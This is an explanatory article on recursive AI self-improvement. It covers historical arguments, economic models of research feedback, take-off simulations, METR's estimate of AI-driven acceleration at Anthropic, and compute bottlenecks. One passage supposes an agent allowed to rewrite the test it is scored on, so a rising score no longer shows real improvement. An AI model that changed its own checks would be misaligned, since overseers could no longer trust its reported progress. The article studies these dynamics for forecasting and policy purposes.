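# How fast and how widely AI could improve itself, and whether one decision could stop it

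## What it means for AI to help improve AI

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems contribute to research that makes better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next round of research. Human researchers may still take part. The companies with the most capable models already do some of this, using them to write code and run experiments for the next ones. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy group at Georgetown University, ran a workshop on the subject in July 2025. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), participants disagreed about whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off. CSET also warned that new data might not settle the disagreement, because people on different sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

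### How developers build a model

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well. Building a better model than the last one takes roughly five steps.

1. A researcher has an idea, such as a new arrangement of the network's layers, a stricter filter on the training text or faster code for the chips.
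2. The team trains small models with and without the change and compares them. Many ideas fail here.
3. The team combines the changes that worked and trains one large model, often for weeks or months on thousands of chips.
4. The raw model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, on worked examples and on tasks with a score.
5. Developers test what the model can do and look for dangerous behaviour before they release it.

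Experiments can use far more computing power than the large run in step 3. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. This is training compute, the computation that goes into a model people end up using. The other 90% was experimental compute, which here means any training that did not directly shape the weights of a public product.

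Much of the research aims to improve algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching a given level of capability with less training compute. One simple measure is the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019. According to Cunningham and colleagues, that amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

AI now helps at all five steps, though unevenly. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and it runs an experiment well once someone has set the goal and the measure of success. Choosing the goal and deciding which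 results to trust were still mainly human jobs in June 2026.

In steps 4 and 5, AI also generates training data and scores answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes models that train on data they generated and models that score other models' output.

To do research, a model needs software around it that supplies instructions, tools, memory and rules for when to stop. Engineers call it scaffolding, or a harness. A research agent is a model with enough scaffolding to plan, run and analyse experiments over many steps.

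### Where the idea came from

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the founding event of AI research, included self-improvement among the topics they proposed for study. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports that attempts to build a system that could learn and improve itself indefinitely failed for the next half-century. Sceptics came to call the hope of building one "the bootstrap fallacy".

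The classic argument that AI could improve AI comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good, a British statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

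In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) turned this idea into a design for a "seed" AI, built to improve itself. He wrote that "recursive self-enhancement" would carry it past human level very quickly. He probably also coined the phrase "recursive self-improvement", though Cunningham and colleagues say its origin is unclear.

Yudkowsky gave the clearest statement of the idea in late 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Suppose somebody asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI itself uses the old algorithm, it can install the new one and become better at solving problems, even though the request looks like any other programming task.

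He compared this to a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total paid is $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, so it grows linearly (*y* = *mt*). If the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, the total grows exponentially, because its growth rate is proportional to what has already accumulated (*dy*/*dt* = *my*).

Yudkowsky did not think such a tidy equation could describe a real self-improving AI. He expected the process either to accelerate explosively or to stop, and two of his examples show that a closed loop does not guarantee continued improvement. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up once but gains nothing more from repeating the process. EURISKO, an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made a few rounds of useful revisions and then stopped improving.

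In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky also proposed a test for telling a strong loop from a weak one. He was answering the objection that progress in computer chips was already recursive, since chip engineers use computers. He asked how much later Intel's next generation of chips would arrive if its engineers had to work on computers from 1998. He then asked how much sooner it would arrive if they had computers from 2018, in sealed boxes so that they got the speed without the design secrets. He admitted that he did not know the answers. The same method applies to AI. Researchers can change the tool, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the next improvement comes faster.

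The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is widely used in 2026, but its meaning varies. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, so it says nobody has achieved it yet. OpenAI sees "early signs" of it in today's systems, according to the newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026). The two companies may agree about the facts and differ only in how they define the term.

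### Four things under one name

Cunningham and colleagues deal with the confusion by giving separate definitions to four notions that people run together.

A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. Most technologies meet this weak condition in some way, and AI has met it for a long time.

Research is automatable when AI can, on its own, improve technology at least as much as human researchers can for the same cost. This definition concerns what AI can do, so research could be automatable even if a laboratory keeps its human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption.

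Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human researchers or chips, don't grow. A thousand researchers could keep working throughout, as long as the acceleration doesn't depend on hiring more.

Strictly, an intelligence explosion means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time, but many writers use the phrase more loosely. A "software intelligence explosion", for example, usually means very fast, accelerating progress from better software on a fixed stock of chips.

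If AI capability, on some agreed scale, doubles every 12 months, growth is rapid but does not accelerate. If instead the first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 4 and the next 3, so that doubling number *n* takes 12/*n* months, progress speeds up forever. But the total time these doublings take grows without limit, so capability stays finite at every date. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before (12 months, 6, 3, 1.5), the times add up to 24 months, and the formula gives infinite capability after two years. No physical process does this. In practice, progress would become extremely fast until it met a limit that the formula leaves out.

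Good inferred an explosion directly from automatable research, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that even fully automated research may slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if research runs short of something AI cannot supply. Acceleration also does not require full automation. The feedback must outpace the rising difficulty of research, and it might do so even if it passes partly through human researchers.

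### Three hard cases

Recursive self-improvement requires that AI contribute to better AI, and that the better AI then contribute more. Most disputed cases clearly meet the first condition. Yudkowsky's test is useful for judging the second, which also requires deciding what the "self" is.

**An agent rewrites only its scaffolding.** The agent edits its own instructions, tools and memory, while the model's weights stay the same. Chen and colleagues call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because scaffolding is text and code that the agent can open and change. Unlike a corrected answer, these changes last after the session ends. The "self" in this case is the model and its scaffolding together.

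Whether an edit makes the agent better at improving itself depends on what the edit changes. A better tool for searching databases makes the agent better at database work. A better procedure for checking edits before keeping them makes every later edit more likely to help, and only that sort of change is recursive. The frozen weights probably still limit how far the agent can improve, and an agent of this kind could easily stop improving, as the compiler does.

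**A system trains new weights for its successor.** Anthropic calls this "closing the loop". The old model doesn't change, so the "self" that improves is the line of models, or perhaps the laboratory that develops them.

AI becomes better at improving AI only if each new model is better at AI research than the last. A new model could give better legal advice without being any more useful for building its successor. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy, and only the narrow ones feed back into AI progress. They warn that narrow gains can also run out. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already reaches 50% of its possible efficiency, even the best AI can at most double that efficiency.

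**A small group uses a frontier lab's model to improve an open-weight one.** A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models in very large data centres. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify. For example, five people at a university could pay for access to a frontier lab's model, have it design experiments and write training data, and use the results to further train an open-weight model they have downloaded.

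The frontier model does the work, but only the open-weight model improves. Although this is AI improving AI, it has so far been a single pass, and neither model has improved itself.

The loop can still close if the open-weight model becomes good enough to do the next round of research, or if the group publishes its method and the frontier lab adopts it. Hanson's posts in the debate with Yudkowsky describe similar loops among tools. One tool aids another if people use it when improving the other, and chains of aid sometimes form a cycle, as when A aids B, B aids C, C aids D, and D aids A. Hanson thought that tools improve together especially quickly when these cycles are short and the links are strong, and that such episodes usually end soon. If a cycle passes through several groups, the "self" in self-improvement is the whole set of groups that share results. Locality is the degree to which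 self-improvement happens inside one group.

### Bounded and open-ended improvement

The three cases differ in what changes. Chen and colleagues' central distinction is about who or what decides that a change is an improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human rater. Open-ended improvement changes both the system and the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed outside standard.

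An agent that rewrites its scaffolding to score higher on a test set by someone else is doing bounded refinement. If it is also allowed to rewrite the test, the process is open-ended, and a rising score is no longer strong evidence of improvement. Similarly, when a system trains its successor, the improvement stays bounded as long as people choose the tests the successor must pass, even if they do little else.

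Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the survey describe bounded refinement, mostly with an automatic signal and a person who audits the outcome. Chen and colleagues also find that self-improvement works best where the evaluator is strongest. Formal checkers are the strongest evaluators, and a model's unaided opinion of its own work is the weakest. They acknowledge one large gap in their evidence, which is that the most advanced work happens inside frontier labs and outsiders see only what the labs publish.

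Bounded refinement can still bring large improvements. Chen and colleagues call it convergent, which is plainly right for a test with a top mark. That is less reassuring when the fixed standard is the amount of training needed to match GPT-2. Researchers have cut that amount by a factor of 700 over seven years, and AI could in principle have done much of the work. A process can have a fixed evaluator and human auditors and still speed up for a long time.

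### Three questions

How fast can the feedback run, and what limits it? Can it run only inside frontier labs, or also in many small groups that learn from each other? Could a single decision by a company, a government or a group of states stop it rather than just slow it down?

Where AI improvement happens affects whether one decision could halt it, because an order stops only the people it reaches. If the loop always needs a frontier lab's data centre, an order to a handful of companies would cover all of it. But if small groups can complete the loop with open weights and published methods, the order would have to reach groups that nobody has counted and that already have copies of what they need. The five people at the university fall in between. A halt at the frontier lab would deny them its next model, and shutting down the service would also take away the current one. They would still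 have the open-weight model they had already improved, but only evidence could show how much further they could get with it alone.

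## When improvement sustains itself

AI progress can keep accelerating on its own only if AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. Economists have studied the same balance in other technologies for decades, and Cunningham and colleagues start from a model the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

### Past ideas as an input

Applied to AI, the Jones model has two inputs. One is research labour, *L*. The other is the level of algorithmic efficiency that earlier research has already reached, *A*. Together they determine how much efficiency improves each year:

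yearly improvement = *L*^*λ* × *A*^*s*

The exponents *λ* and *s* are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If *s* is 0.5, 1% higher efficiency makes the yearly improvement 0.5% larger.

Whether progress accelerates depends on the growth rate, the yearly improvement divided by the level already reached. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and efficiency quadruples while the number of researchers stays the same. The yearly improvement doubles, but the level is now four times as high, so the growth rate halves. The growth rate would stay constant if *s* were exactly 1 and rise if *s* were above 1.

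Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady growth has needed more and more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms also give values below 1 when they count only the feedback from past ideas to new ones.

### AI as a second input

Cunningham and colleagues then add AI capability, *C*, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. They hold training compute fixed at first. Models work alongside human researchers to find better algorithms, and more capable models find them faster. This creates a second loop, because better algorithms in turn make models more capable.

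The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, and 1% more capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.2%, the loop has a strength of 0.4. Acceleration is self-sustaining when the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1:

*s* + (strength of the AI loop) > 1

If *s* is 0.5 and the AI loop is 0.4, the total is 0.9, and the growth rate of efficiency has fallen by about 21% by the time efficiency has risen tenfold. If the AI loop is 0.6, the total is 1.1, and the growth rate is 26% higher after the same tenfold rise. The total can therefore exceed 1 even when neither loop does. The elasticities can also change, so the condition might hold one year and fail the next, for example if research runs short of data, chips or human judgement.

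To connect this to data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort. Capability now affects discovery by adding to research effort, so the AI loop has three steps. Let *e* be the response of discovery to research effort, *q* the response of research effort to capability, and *p* the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. The condition becomes *s* + *e* × *q* × *p* > 1. Subtracting *s* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *s* gives

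[*e* / (1 − *s*)] × *q* × *p* > 1

The term in square brackets is the return to research. It is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if research effort goes up by 1% and stays there. When progress is steady, the return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so nobody has to measure *e* and *s* separately.

### Working the numbers

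Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Staff numbers at frontier labs and the world's stock of AI chips have each grown at about the same rate. The return to research is therefore about ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

They measure how capability responds to efficiency, *p*, with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI built by combining models' scores on many benchmarks. Across past models, multiplying training compute by *e* (about 2.7) goes with a gain of about 6.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as extra compute, and capability is defined so that each point multiplies it by the same factor, *p* is 6.5.

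The unknown factor is how much research effort rises with capability. For the product to exceed 1, effort must rise by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, per ECI point. Gaining one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. With a return to research of 1, that 15% gain also makes further progress harder, so keeping up the old growth rate takes 15% more research effort. If the extra point itself supplies that effort, progress sustains itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

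Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in a survey. Spread over the 16 points, that gain is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. The product of the three factors is then about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

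In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call this calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it is self-reported and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would give about 4% per point. Research also needs more than labour, so a company whose engineers work four times as fast does not get four times the research effort.

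Other inputs could move the result in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues list a separate estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all sources of improvement are counted. With that figure and the same research effort, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the labs knows how much they spend on AI coding compared with salaries and experiments, so the return to research is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

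The calibration also leaves out the revenue from more capable models, which buys chips and data for the next ones. Including these feedback loops makes the condition easier to meet, though Cunningham and colleagues expect them to be slower.

The most serious weakness is that 9% is an average over a period in which the response was probably rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) notes that the coding speed-up reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. If the surveys are accurate, most of the fourfold gain came in those months, and the response was above 15% if Anthropic's models gained fewer than about 7.5 ECI points in that time. Lifland and his co-authors do not take the surveys at face value, and Kokotajlo's estimate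 of the speed-up in August was twofold. Still, a constant bias would not by itself produce such a steep rise.

### Fast progress below the threshold

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a closely related threshold by asking what happens to a small improvement over successive development cycles. His reproduction number resembles the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects:

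reproduction number = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is the strength of the feedback, meaning how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. Burtsev calls *χ* operational closure, and it is the fraction of that gain that survives development. The rate at which research gets harder as capability rises is *σ*. Suppose an improvement could make later research 6% more productive, but half the gain is lost in testing and integration, and the remaining problems are 4% harder. The reproduction number is then 3/4, so the effect of the improvement dies away over later cycles.

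Closure and autonomy are different properties. Closure can be high even when people review every AI contribution, if they review quickly and use what works. A fully automated lab can have low closure if most of its output fails evaluation and never gets into the next model.

In Burtsev's basic model, the reproduction number does not depend on the number of researchers or the amount of money. Doubling both speeds up the feedback, but the lab also reaches the harder problems sooner, and the two effects cancel out. An AI company can therefore make very rapid progress just by spending a lot, even if its reproduction number is below 1.

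Feedback below 1 also speeds up progress. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration gives a product of 0.56. If outside research inputs keep growing steadily while training compute stays fixed, that growth improves the models, which adds 56% as much growth again. That extra growth improves the models further and adds another 31% of the original growth, and so on. Total growth is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times what the outside inputs would achieve without feedback. AI could therefore more than double the pace of research without progress being self-sustaining. If the outside inputs stopped growing, progress would gradually slow.

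It may be equally hard to see when the reproduction number passes 1. Just above 1, each improvement leads to slightly more than one further improvement, so the effects build up slowly. With the starting values from Burtsev's scenarios, a reproduction number of 1.1 makes a small lead grow by less than 1% a year, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary progress on any benchmark. The lead grows faster if research moves faster or the reproduction number rises further, and more slowly if there is a long delay between cycles.

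Burtsev illustrates the model with four scenarios that differ only in the feedback strength *a*. Capability runs from 0, where AI is today, to 1, the limit of the current approach to building it. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence at human tasks, at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which performs far better on the same tasks, at 0.8. He chose 24 years as the time to reach AGI without feedback, to match expert surveys with median dates around 2050.

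| Scenario | Feedback strength | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly above 1 | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Temporary take-off | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

In the smooth-scaling scenario, the reproduction number never gets near 1, yet ASI arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. In the next scenario, the number barely exceeds 1 and falls back below 1 well before AGI, but feedback still almost halves the time to AGI. Feedback shortens the later stage most because its effects accumulate. In the rapid transition, for example, AGI arrives 19.5 years earlier and ASI 91 years earlier.

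All of these episodes end because research gets harder without bound as capability approaches its limit of 1. A new approach to building AI could raise that limit and start another episode. The scenarios are not forecasts, since no study has measured *a*, *χ* or *σ* for AI research, and Burtsev picked the four values of *a* to produce four kinds of behaviour.

### The case for a fast take-off

Cunningham and colleagues' calibration describes research that people still largely direct. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) considers what would happen after AI has taken over all of the research, if no new chips were added.

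In a toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the number of papers instead grows by half each time, the second doubling takes 3 papers and is over in 1.5 months. Each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the whole infinite series would fit into 8 months. Progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, and slows down if it grows by more.

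Eth and Davidson express this as *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1. Once AI does all the research, *r* plays the same role as the product of Cunningham and colleagues' three factors. The best data came from computer vision, where Epoch AI estimated *r* at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson put *r* between 1 and 4 when they included gains in capability and improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and the AI researchers in their scenario would not.

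Progress could still be fast if *r* is below 1. If software first doubles in one month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software improves about 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, to the recent yearly growth in AI capacity from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the speed in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In their scenario, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges:

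- Full automation at first makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.
- The value of *r* starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and falls as software nears its limits.
- Software can improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16 before it reaches those limits, which is 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

In about 60% of the simulations, more than three years of AI progress fit into one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years did. A year of AI progress here includes the usual contribution from extra chips, estimated at half. The simulated progress comes from software alone, so fitting three years of AI progress into one year requires six years' worth of software progress.

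The median for *r* depends on a series of judgements. Davidson and Houlden started with the 1.4 from computer vision and doubled it to 2.8, because better training also makes models more capable. They raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. Then they lowered it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at new scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen by 2030. Slightly different choices at a few of these steps would put the median below 1.

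The 60% figure depends less on *r* than one might expect, because most of the speed comes from the initial jump. At the median values, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before. If software progress became six times faster and stayed at that speed, three years of AI progress would fit into one year. Under Davidson and Houlden's range, a jump at least that large has about a 60% probability, which matches their main result. The match is partly luck, because progress in the simulations speeds up or slows down after the jump, but it shows that their forecast could come true even if AI progress never became self-sustaining.

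Davidson and Houlden got the eightfold median from surveys of a few AI researchers, a simple economic model and other forecasters' analysis. These sources mostly gave higher figures, which they lowered to be cautious. They also assumed that the company never pauses to run safety checks or to let its staff understand what the AI has done.

### The evidence from November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the feedback more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points on its version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8). METR guesses that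 AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The uncertainty is wider than that interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The 80% is a judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

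Even so, the report changed some forecasts substantially. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, had been moving its dates for some time. One milestone it forecasts is the automated coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. By August, his median was November 2027 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was January 2030.

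In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

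They calculate from METR's figures that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4%. They tried to find out why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

Lifland and colleagues get several of their new dates from simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, even without further acceleration. Fitting an exponential to staff reports of how much AI helps them gives a date of mid-2028. Another method is directly relevant to the 9% estimate. They argue that each extra ECI point must recently have been adding more to research productivity than the point before. If that increase continues linearly, the superhuman researcher arrives in July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was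 already helping a year ago.

The earliest date, February 2027, comes from their old model after they discarded every simulated history that did not match METR's estimate. It deserves the least weight because the actual outcome had a very low probability in that model, so the filtering kept only the most extreme runs. When they also required a plausible speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later.

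### Where the estimates part ways

Cunningham and colleagues could be right about mid-2026 and Davidson and Houlden right about what follows full automation. While AI does only some of the research, a better model improves only that part, and human work limits the rest. Once AI does all of it, every improvement adds to the whole research workforce. Research effort should therefore respond more strongly to capability as automation spreads, perhaps with a steep rise near the end, so today's reading of 0.56 is weak evidence of what the reading will be at that point.

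Forecasters still disagree about how far extra thinking can make up for a fixed supply of chips for experiments. Both Forethought papers assume it can do so to a considerable degree. If it can do so less than they assume, both *r* and the initial jump would be smaller. Forecasters also disagree about how much a more capable model contributes to research. Davidson and Houlden doubled *r* to account for this factor alone, based on toy experiments and studies of human productivity.

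We can't tell from METR's finding whether the feedback is above or below 1. In the simple calculation above, feedback of 0.56 eventually makes progress 2.3 times as fast, which is a larger speedup than METR measured. The speed of the change is harder to explain with weak feedback. If AI made Anthropic's progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November, then the speed it added more than tripled in six months, from 20% to 70%. That increase could be the early part of a self-sustaining acceleration, but the pace could also rise like that for a while before levelling off at a new steady rate.

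In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. She also writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The elasticity condition is about whether it compounds. To find out, METR or someone else would need to repeat the measurement over several generations of models and see whether each ECI point adds more to research than the last.

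### Narrow and broad acceleration

METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. AI could improve faster at these tasks without improving much faster at others, because the feedback that sustains improvement requires only narrow capabilities.

Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them at a similar rate. Suppose the loops for narrow capability add up to 1.2, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates. If each 1% of extra efficiency also weakens the response of broad capability by 0.3%, the total for broad capability is only 0.9. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster, but progress in the wider economy would not accelerate. This might happen if broad skills depended on data that remained scarce.

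Even the narrow acceleration could be short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold cut in the computing that process uses reduces the total from 100 to 55. Another tenfold cut reduces it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where each test takes many. A spurt could still lead to further improvement if it produced an algorithm that let models learn new tasks from very few examples.

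The two forecasts from the AI Futures Project therefore depend on different conditions. Narrow progress could be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, provided it includes the judgement to choose good experiments. AI that beats top experts at virtually every task must also be good at work whose results are hard to score.

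## How far computing power limits the rate

Researchers usually cannot tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a model will help, so they need chips to test it. Promising ideas then need larger trials, and Epoch AI notes that checking whether an algorithm scales well often takes a lot of compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas considers such experiments essential before a lab commits to a long and costly training run.

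If AI took over the research while the number of chips stayed the same, it could produce ideas much faster than it could test them. How much this shortage of testing would slow progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Trials already use most of the computing power. The 90% estimate for OpenAI covered only that company in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) added two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI ($5 billion in total), 12.3% at Z.ai ($216 million) and 22.6% at MiniMax ($141 million), so the pattern holds across very different budgets. Experiments waste more chip time on waiting and debugging, so the final runs' share of the calculations is probably somewhat higher. The rest of the spending also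 includes generating training data and training models that the companies never released.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) uses measured records from the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models. Of 8.34 million hours of chip time, 6.85 million (82%) went to experiments, failed runs and other development work. The share was about 50% for an earlier set of models, and it rose because training now has more stages, each of which needs its own trials. Development took 68.5% of the chip time in pretraining, the first stage, and over 91% in every stage of post-training. For the model Moshi, final training took less than 4% of the project's compute, according to *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026).

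These shares don't prove that labs need so many experiments. Labs may run a lot of them because chips have cost less than the researcher time needed to plan experiments carefully.

### A formula with a ceiling

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is 2, a lab that minimises its costs will use four times as much compute per researcher. If it is 0.5, the lab will use 1.4 times as much, and if it is 0, the ratio won't change. Economists call two inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

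The constant-elasticity production function assumes that this number is the same for every mix of inputs. For AI research it can take this form:

speed of progress = [*w* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *w*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*K* is experimental compute and *L* is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The weight *w* sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The exponent *ρ* determines the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − *ρ*).

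An exponent of −0.4 gives an elasticity of about 0.7. If compute stays at 1 and both inputs have a weight of 0.5, *L*^−0.4 shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the formula approaches 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. Progress therefore never becomes more than about 5.7 times as fast, however many researchers the lab adds. With an exponent of −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times the original rate.

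| Exponent *ρ* | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | no ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI used this kind of reasoning to argue against a software intelligence explosion. Using an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing, they concluded that the explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reconstructs the argument with the formula above. He reports that economists' estimates of the exponent range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Research would also slow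 again after nearing its ceiling, because ideas keep getting harder to find.

The ceilings depend heavily on the assumption of equal weights. *w* is the percentage by which progress speeds up when compute rises by 1% from today's mix of inputs. Cunningham and colleagues show that *w* equals compute's share of research spending if a lab spends its money efficiently. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the rest, *w* would be two thirds, and the ceilings would fall from 5.7 to 2.8 and from 32 to 7.6.

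### Evidence from four labs

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity at AI labs directly.

They first worked out what depends on it. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research labour grows along with efficiency. As before, let *s* be the response of discovery to past ideas and *λ* its response to research effort. The condition for explosive growth then has three versions:

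- If compute and labour are substitutes, *s* + *λ* must exceed 1.
- If the elasticity is exactly 1, *s* + (1 − *w*) × *λ* must exceed 1.
- If they are complements, *s* alone must exceed 1.

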